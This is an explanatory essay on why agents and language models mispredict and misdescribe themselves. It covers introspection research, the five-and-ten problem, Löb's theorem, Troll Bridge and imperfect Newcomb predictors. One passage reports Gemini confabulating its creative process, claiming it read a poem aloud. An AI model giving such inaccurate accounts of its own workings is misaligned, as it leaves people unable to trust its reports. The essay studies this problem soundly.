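# Unreliable self-prediction and self-report in reasoning agents and AI systems

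## What it means for an agent to predict and describe itself

People plan around predictions of their own behaviour, and those predictions can be wrong. For example, a translator agrees to deliver a manuscript in three weeks, knowing that she will need to work at weekends and expecting to do so, but then she doesn't. She correctly estimated the manuscript's length and how many pages she can translate in an hour, but mispredicted her own behaviour.

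*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes the common case of academics who carry a full briefcase home on Fridays, intending to finish everything in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. They recognize that their past forecasts were too optimistic, yet still believe the present one is realistic.

An agent's self-model is whatever it uses to represent its own dispositions, abilities, states or future acts. The translator's self-model includes the belief that she works at weekends when she has to. A self-model need not be something the agent could put into words, and in a machine it may be part of a program. A predictor is anything that forecasts an agent's behaviour, whether the agent itself or somebody else, such as the publisher who has seen the translator miss deadlines before. A self-report is a statement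 an agent makes about its own states, reasons, abilities or actions. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how far to trust self-reports, and AI researchers joined them once language models began to talk about themselves.

### Why an agent needs a model of itself

Much of the theory of rational choice doesn't require an agent to model itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game takes button presses as input and outputs pixels. Alexei can model the whole game in his head, so he can work out what each sequence of presses would do and pick the best. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

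Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her actions are facts about that world, and so is how tired she will be on Saturday. Any plan that requires her to act later depends on such facts, so if she ignores herself when planning, she misses something that determines whether the plan works.

Other people give the translator another reason to predict herself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the other agents around an agent are also predicting it. The publisher books a printer based on what he expects of the translator, so to predict him she has to know what he expects, and for that she needs some idea of how she looks to someone predicting her. In the paper's mathematical theory, an agent therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe, and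 it starts out uncertain about both. What it learns about itself can then be evidence about agents like it. In the extreme case of two copies of one program, each can learn what the other will do by learning what it will do itself.

However, an agent's model of itself has to be simpler than the agent. A complete model of the world would contain a complete model of the agent, including the model in its head, but as Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." If an agent's memory holds *n* bits, an exact record of that memory's state also takes *n* bits, which leaves no room for anything else.

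An agent can partly get around this problem by containing a full copy of its own source code, which is usually far smaller than all the states the program may pass through. But having the code is not the same as knowing what it will output. If the agent tried to learn its decision by first running an exact copy of itself, the copy would first have to run another copy, and so on, so none of them would ever decide. The agent can still reason about its code and prove some things about what the code will do, though this has its own problems. Meulemans and colleagues describe ideal agents that include the true universe, themselves included, among the possibilities they consider. These agents rely on a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that no ordinary computer can provide.

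So a real agent has to rely on a summary of itself. A summary can be perfectly true ("I never work on Sundays") and still leave things out, which is a problem only if the agent's plan depends on them.

### Three sources of self-knowledge

The translator could have based her forecast on her record. Daryl Bem put this kind of evidence at the centre of the self-perception theory he proposed in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, Bem held that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly by watching what they do and in what circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of someone who works out that they like Thai food from the fact that they keep driving across town to get it.

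She could also have reasoned from general beliefs about agents of her kind. Translators work late when a deadline is close, and she is a translator, so she will work late. People seldom notice themselves reasoning this way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that most self-knowledge comes from a theory of how minds work, which people apply to themselves as well as to others. According to Gopnik, this knowledge feels immediate only because people are practised at applying the theory, much as a chess master seems to just see that a move is strong. If Gopnik is right, people's feeling that they are looking directly into their own minds is poor evidence that they are.

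Finally, she could have consulted her internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. A hungry person knows they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while other people have to rely on a facial expression, a remark or a physiological measurement. The translator may notice a firm resolve to work on Saturday, or a sinking feeling at the thought.

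Philosophers mostly confine introspection to what is going on in the mind now or was a moment ago, and this limit matters a great deal for planning. The Stanford entry notes that one can introspect one's present attitude to an election but cannot know by introspection alone how one will feel if the favoured candidate loses. Similarly, the translator can detect her resolve on Tuesday, but she needs her record or her general beliefs to infer whether it will last until Saturday.

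A correct self-prediction can come from several sources. Suppose a woman says "I won't work this weekend" and turns out to be right. She might have counted up past weekends, reflected that hardly anyone keeps a resolution to work on weekends, noticed how exhausted she was, or resolved to rest. A listener who checks only whether she was right doesn't learn how she knew. This matters because the sources fail in different circumstances. Her record misleads once she has changed, general beliefs about people fail where she is unusual, and a resolve that is sincere on Tuesday may be gone by Saturday.

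An agent may also have a record of its past conduct and not use it. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people explain away their past failures. An academic might blame last month's wasted weekend on a visit from the in-laws, and since the in-laws aren't coming this time, the failure seems irrelevant to the new forecast. Yet few people are surprised when a colleague hands in a review late. An outsider with the same record may well predict an agent's future conduct better than the agent does.

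### How language models produce text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation (Zakharova, *Missing the Subject*). Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is.

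Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights (the stored numbers that determine how it responds) until it predicts that writing well. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant is helpful. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a particular text) vary with the input. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer.

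When a user asks a model whether it is sure of something, the model generates its reply by the same process as any other sentence. All three sources of self-knowledge have counterparts in a language model. Its past behaviour is recorded in the conversation, and training may have left further traces of it in the weights. It can draw general beliefs from what people have written about minds and AI. Its internal states are its activations. A written chain of thought counts as behaviour, since anyone who can see the text can draw the same conclusions from it as the model can.

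### Introspection and privileged access

Introspection is forming a self-report by drawing on one's own internal states, and not only on evidence that outsiders also have. Philosophers commonly add that it gives people privileged access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates the claim that self-knowledge is especially secure from the claim that people sometimes reach it by a method nobody else can use to learn about their minds. A minority of philosophers reject both claims. Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing oneself differs from knowing others at most in degree, and that any difference arises simply because people are always present to observe their own behaviour.

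*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection for language models. On this definition, a model introspects when what it reports about its own workings is accurate and a causal process connects the report to the state or mechanism it describes. The definition is meant to avoid assuming that the model is conscious or can directly observe its internal states.

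*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the lightweight definition of introspection with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake, and the person correctly reports that they have a fever. The report meets the definition because it is true and the fever caused it, through the reading, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. The two teams disagree in the same way about a model that guesses its own sampling temperature from a sentence it has just written, a case that Song and colleagues went on to test.

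Under their own definition, an AI introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" that is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. A model whose reports are right 60 per cent of the time would qualify if the best outsider using no more computation were right 55 per cent of the time. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would not qualify if an outsider could match it by reading the same text. Without the limit on computation, privileged access would hardly exist for software, because anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can recalculate everything that happens inside it.

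Privileged access is a way of learning about oneself that is more reliable than any method available to an outsider with the same or fewer resources. This definition is more useful in practice than the lightweight version because, if a model's account of itself is no better than an outside evaluator's, anyone relying on it might as well ask the evaluator.

Later papers use slightly different criteria. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot. Song and colleagues also let the observer examine the model's internals, if doing so takes little enough computation. A state could therefore pass Aoki and colleagues' test but fail Song and colleagues' if a simple measurement of the activations reveals it better than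 the model's own report does. *Latent Introspection* (2026) combines the two older ideas, requiring a report to be causally connected to the internal state and unavailable to third parties without special access.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A language model computes everything from its internal states, including its judgement that a film review is favourable, and nobody concludes from that judgement that it has introspected. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation pattern passes some threshold. The rule could be reliable without representing the state *as* a state of the system, which they think introspection in the strong sense requires. They accept that other philosophical accounts, on which people know themselves by inference, require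 less.

Zakharova makes a different objection, that current models have no lasting subject that could have self-knowledge. Both objections may be correct about what counts as self-knowledge. But someone who only wants to know whether to believe a self-report can get most of what they need from the comparison with an outsider.

The comparison is necessary because agents can confabulate, giving a sincere-sounding account of themselves that was not produced by the facts it describes. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model replied that, among other things, it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Human writers do read their drafts aloud and say so, and the model had learned from a great deal of human writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026)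 gives the same explanation: the training data contain demonstrations of introspection, from which a model can make up claims about its mental states without examining anything.

A confabulated account can be true. Gemini also said that it had chosen a simple scheme of rhyming couplets, and the poem does rhyme in couplets. An account is a confabulation because of how it was produced, so one that happens to be true can pass every check on its accuracy. Confabulation also differs from lying, since the speaker need not know, or even be able to know, what really happened.

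### What a wrong self-prediction can do

A false self-prediction sometimes does no harm. If a translator wrongly expects to work weekends, but the manuscript turns out to be easy enough to finish on weekdays, the error doesn't affect her and she may never discover it. More often, the error leads to a bad plan. She turns down a co-translator, for example, because she expects not to need one. The harm depends on what she put at risk by relying on the prediction, and only loosely on how far off it was.

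The error can also mislead other people. The publisher books the printer because he believes her, and he may lose more than she does. A self-report can cause such harm even when the agent never acts on it, as when a company gives a program a task because the program said it could do it.

In these cases the prediction doesn't affect the behaviour, but sometimes it does. The translator may be so sure she will work at weekends that she does too little on weekdays, and by Saturday the backlog is too discouraging to start on. Her confidence in the forecast has then helped to make it false. Demski and Garrabrant give a purer example, in which someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong. However careful the mapmaker is, the map will be inaccurate. If the builders are more cooperative, there may be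 a fixed point, which is a map that turns out to be accurate after they have responded to it.

A prediction can also make itself true. A translator who is convinced that she never works at weekends leaves her manuscript at the office on Friday, and so doesn't work. Her prediction was correct, but she may be wrong about what she would have done with the manuscript at home. Perhaps she would have worked happily, but she won't find out, because her belief keeps her from bringing it home. Demski and Garrabrant warn that artificial agents can have the same problem. An agent that wrongly rates an action as bad will avoid it, and may therefore miss the only experience that could have corrected the rating.

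## The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent proves facts about its own choice

The translator who leaves her manuscript at the office could still discover her mistake by taking it home once. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent reasons validly from complete knowledge of its own program and ends up wrong about an action it never takes.

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both, and cares only about how much money it ends up with. It should take the ten, but it is hard to write a general decision procedure that reliably does so when the agent can also reason about itself. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the failure informally. Someone who knows that they always go for the most money supposes that they will take the $5. They infer that the $5 must be more money than the $10, and conclude that they should take the $5.

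### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

A common way to rate an action is to ask how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent takes it. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Suppose the agent knows its program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. Then it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, and also to taking the $10 and ending up with ten dollars. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent cannot rate the better option. As Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of its world has this problem with every action except the one it will take.

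### How the agent proves that it should take the $5

Unlike an agent that divides by zero, an agent that relies on logical proof can go wrong without any sign of trouble. Demski and Garrabrant show this with two short programs, one of which is the agent. Each program can refer to the other's source code, and the agent can also refer to its own.

```
Universe U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

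Agent A():
    spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If its search is long enough, it always finds such a proof, although one would expect none to exist.

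The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove, even if the system is sound. For example, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the statement that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1.

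The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. The system has now proved that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. Because it has proved S, it can also prove that S is provable, and P follows.

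Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In classical logic a statement "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y may be, so the second half of P is also true.
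5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own system can prove the conclusion in step 5. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they use the term spurious counterfactual for the same mistake in agents that don't work by proof. A spurious counterfactual is a false belief about what an action would lead to, derived from the agent's knowledge that it will not take that action. The sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true as a logical conditional because the agent never takes the 10, but the agent treats it as a claim about what the ten-dollar bill is worth, and that claim is false.

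Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more certain to find the proof. Limited resources don't avoid the problem in general either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

Experience doesn't correct the belief either. The agent expects $5 from taking the $5 and gets it, and because it never takes the $10, it never sees that it was wrong about the $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the same problem in an agent that learns its expectations from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market among simple programs called traders. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money and bets that taking the $10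 would pay badly. The market cancels this bet whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. A trader with that much money is a worst case, but the market never reduces its influence, however many rounds the agent plays.

### Shorter proofs and a little uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they slightly rigged their agent, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. A fairer agent would search for a proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the better proven result. In the simple universe above, this agent takes the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But if the universe's code is replaced by a tangled program that always gives the same results, the shortest proof is spurious, because it can skip the tangled code that a correct proof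 has to work through.

Another common suggestion is that a real agent can never be quite certain what it will do, because it can't be certain of its hardware. That uncertainty removes the division by zero, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will go left at a fork. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. It therefore expects going right to be terrible, and goes left. If it always goes left only because of this reasoning, something is wrong, since the right-hand path may be perfectly good. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had hit it. If it did take that action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, and this imagined cost can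 make the best action look worse than its usual one.

### Making the agent try the other action

One possible fix is to force the agent to test its belief about the $10, which it otherwise never does. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε, and so eventually learns what each one pays. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

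Exploration solves the plain five-and-ten problem if the agent faces it often enough. Garrabrant's version of the learning agent learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds. But an agent that keeps trying every action will sometimes do something disastrous, such as shutting itself off permanently.

Random trials can also mislead an agent. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Stealing as a rare random experiment may be profitable, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not think a one-off worth punishing. But an agent with a settled policy of stealing wouldn't get the job, so an agent that learned about stealing only from its experiments would overrate it. Garrabrant makes the same point with a relative of Newcomb's problem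 (in which a reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice): the agent gets something for taking the 10 and much more for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor can't foresee the random trials, so the agent concludes from them that the prediction doesn't depend on its choice. It settles on the 10 and misses the larger reward.

A reader called Gurkenglas proposed a way to avoid the drawbacks of real trials in a comment under *Decision Theory* (2018), a blog version of Demski and Garrabrant's argument. The agent would take the unusual action with an infinitely small but nonzero probability ε. If this agent found the spurious proof, it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. Its expected payoff would be 5 + 5ε, whereas the spurious proof implies 5 − 5ε, so finding the proof would no longer make it true.

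Garrabrant replied by adding a twin with the same source code and a rule that both get nothing unless they make the same choice. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own choice, it can still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, so taking the $10 again appears to earn nothing. Gurkenglas answered that the twin also has an infinitely small chance of deviating, which would block that proof too. They didn't settle the disagreement, but Garrabrant's example shows that the proposal depends on knowing which parts of the world count as the agent.

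### The chicken rule

The chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe", is a more direct repair. If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as the agent's logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the proved statement false.

The chicken rule breaks the argument for taking the $5. Suppose again that the agent can prove that taking the $10 leads to $0. From the universe's code, it can also prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. Both statements can be true only if it doesn't take the $10, so it has proved that it won't, and the rule makes it take the $10. Proving that taking the $10 leads to $0 therefore no longer makes that statement true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

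Soares and Fallenstein describe a decision procedure that gets the same protection without a separate rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. If the agent could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption. It would then take the action after all. The procedure is much less reliable when it evaluates another program's options. Given a program that always outputs "Low", it may pick "Medium" as that program's best option when "High" would lead to a better outcome.

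The post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes a way around the chicken rule. In its example, an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures a number at any other time. Using scans of the agent's brain, one might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose 10, it would also picture a 10. That is a contradiction, so one can prove that choosing 10 would lead to any payoff at all.

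The rule would protect an agent that drew every consequence of what it knew, but no real agent does this. Such an agent would go one step further from "I will picture a 5 and nothing else" to "I will not choose 10", which triggers the rule. In Garrabrant's example, an agent never proves the plain statement that it takes the 5. It does prove a longer statement, that it takes the 5 and that 1 + 1 = 2, which is enough to complete the spurious argument.

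### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a harder problem for the chicken rule, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by wading, which is worth 0, or by using a bridge, which is worth 10 if the agent gets across safely. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in PA and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe.

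The agent takes whichever action it can prove to have the highest payoff, and wades if it can't prove anything useful. It reasons as follows.

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. My code lets me do that only if I have also proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. These two results together prove that I don't cross. But I can also prove that my search finds the better result and that I therefore do cross. So my logic is inconsistent.
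4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent wades through the stream. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

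In a second version, the agent weighs risks, and its refusal to cross is harder to excuse. It crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Nearly the same proof works, and it doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. The agent would give up a gain of 10 even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a point. Caution doesn't explain this, because a cautious agent would compare the gain with the risk, and this one is certain that crossing would set off the explosion.

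Exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski says, without giving the proof, that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, then find the argument and stop. An agent that learns only by trial and error can keep crossing if it starts optimistic enough. Agents that reason about themselves therefore seem to need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to another proof of the same kind.

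Many replies to *Troll Bridge* dispute its moral. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. The commenter argued that if the agent crossed, it must have proved its logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it had better not cross. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move on the grounds that only poor players endanger their queen and a poor player would bungle the next moves. The commenter replied that someone who has been playing badly all day might be right to avoid risky moves. Demski agreed, but maintained that it makes no sense for the player to expect bad play *because* they made the move when the only thing wrong with the move is the bad play expected to follow.

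This seems right, and it counts against the agent that weighs risks much more than against the one that needs proof. The agent that needs proof has a separate reason to stay off the bridge, because it can never prove the bridge safe. Demski came to a similar view and suggested concentrating on the probabilistic version.

Another reader suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would also miss a lot of useful reasoning. Demski doesn't expect trolls of this kind to be common, but uses the case to test theories of what "would" happen.

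### Whether an agent should derive its own act at all

Eisenstat's earlier post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains the same problem without the troll. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that the real consequences of an action are those with short proofs. Eisenstat constructed an agent for which the counterintuitive consequence has a short proof, while any proof of the intuitive one is too long for the agent's search to find. Eisenstat says the argument runs "causally backwards". It assumes that the agent acts and infers that its proof search succeeded, although the search causes the act. When people ask what would happen if they did something, they normally consider the effects of the act and hold its causes fixed.

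Several critics conclude that a decision-maker shouldn't treat its own act as one more fact to derive. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent's beliefs about crossing are right for an outsider watching it but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. An outsider who saw such an agent step onto the bridge should indeed expect an explosion. Similarly, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects to inferring how good an option is from the fact that one chose it. (Philosophers have a related dispute about whether someone who is still deliberating can predict their own choice at all.)

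A comment under *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* turns this view into code. For each action, the agent removes its own source code from what it knows, adds the bare assumption that it takes that action, and calculates the payoff. Without knowledge of its program, it can't prove which action it will take, and it picks the $10. The commenter also recognized that the fix has a drawback, because it restores a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. That boundary is easy to place in the five-and-ten problem, but much harder to place if the world also contains the agent's twin, or an interviewer who has read its code, because the agent then has to decide whether to replace those copies as well.

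Shmi, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, argued instead that an agent that already knows what it will do has no reason to ask what would happen otherwise, since anyone who did otherwise would be a slightly different agent. On this view, the agent can examine its algorithm, see that it takes the $10 and stop there. Vladimir Nesov asked what the agent should do if the examination shows that it takes the $5. Shmi thought that only a faulty analysis could give that result, but in Demski and Garrabrant's example a correct analysis shows that the agent takes the $5.

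People don't seem to have this problem. In the same discussion, Demski suggests that someone who knows they will take the $10 may also have absurd beliefs about the alternative, for example that they would have to be blind to take the $5. Those beliefs are harmless because they count against the worse option.

### Later proposals

Some researchers have tried to change the logic. Löb's theorem requires a system that can combine its proofs, check them and form sentences about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow such sentences, and offers two replacements that block the theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use probabilities instead of proofs to study when an agent can trust its future self, a question on which Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work.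 Neither proposal alone tells an agent what an untaken action would have led to. *Counterfactual Induction* tries to do so by building a measure of proof length into a logical inductor, but *Troll Bridge* warns that approaches based on proof length are open to the same kind of counterexample.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out requirements for a rational agent without defining what reward the agent would have received from other actions. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The theory requires that, on average, the agent not expect more reward than it gets. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keep testing it by taking the recommended action. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis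 only if the tests show that the promises are false.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" passes every test. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, so it must earn an average of $10 a round in the long run. The agent has to try taking the $10, so a spurious proof can't keep it believing that the $10 is worthless.

The guarantee holds only in the long run. The agent may still take the $5 any finite number of times first, so the theory cannot guide an agent that faces the choice only once. The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe also aims only at the reward for its present decision and ignores the effect on later ones, so the theory does not protect against a test that does permanent damage.

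## Newcomb's problem when the predictor is sometimes wrong

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on someone else's prediction of its choice, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the trouble comes from the agent predicting itself. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) was the first published discussion of it.

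A player faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined her, forecast her choice, and set the contents of the opaque box, which she can no longer change. It put the million in the box if it expected her to one-box and left the box empty otherwise.

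*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb said he would take one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Nozick favoured taking both, and reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is.

### The causal, evidential and functional answers

Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the action can't affect. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) says he would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, because taking it would not affect whether he got his million. If the opaque box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

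Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it. The player would expect a full box if she learned that she had one-boxed and an empty one if she learned that she had two-boxed, so by this theory she should one-box if the predictor is reliable.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third answer, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing the same function, much as two separate calculators get the same answer to the same sum. The agent should therefore assume that if it decided differently, the forecast would differ too, so it one-boxes. If the predictor's model is imperfect, the link between decision and forecast is weaker but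 still exists.

Functional and evidential decision theory give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the standard evidential view, an agent should refrain because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists would smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't model anybody's decision, so the agent has no reason to imagine the lesion changing with the decision.

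Under the functional answer, an agent that will in fact one-box has to suppose that its decision function outputs "two-box", which is mathematically impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, which they acknowledge. Much the same difficulty produced spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem.

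One-boxers also point out that they usually leave with a million, while two-boxers usually don't. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards a predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box.

### How reliable the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. On the evidential calculation, the two options are worth

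one-boxing: 1,000,000*p*

two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*).

One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, which means *p* > 0.5005. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. At *p* = 0.6, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy, but Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would take only one.

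Because the threshold is so low, the predictor doesn't need unusual abilities. Lewis argues that another person in the same position can serve as the predictor, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a version of Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90 per cent of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the opponent's, its expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

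The 0.5005 threshold assumes that the predictor is equally good at recognizing one-boxers and two-boxers. To drop that assumption, let *a* be the probability that the opaque box is full given that the player one-boxes, and *b* the probability that it is full given that she two-boxes. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when

1,000,000*a* > 1,000 + 1,000,000*b*, or *a* − *b* > 0.001.

Lewis equivalently requires the predictor's average reliability across the two choices, (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, to exceed 0.5005.

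Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to *a* − *b*. Suppose 90 per cent of players one-box and the predictor forecasts "one box" for everybody. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1 because it fills the box for everyone. The player learns nothing about the box from her choice, and she should take both on any of the three theories. Now suppose another predictor, in the same population, fills the box for 2 per cent of one-boxers and for no two-boxers. It is right less than 12 per cent of the time, yet one-boxing has an evidential value of $20,000, against $1,000 for two-boxing.

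Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing in 1975 that a predictor can be highly accurate overall without being accurate about each choice. In an experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people both rates. They told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92 per cent of those who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, as had 17 per cent of those who took both boxes. Box A held 20 points. Here *a* − *b* is 0.75, and one-boxing needs a difference of only 20/250, or 0.08. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box. The program did not exist and the stakes were only about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do for a million.

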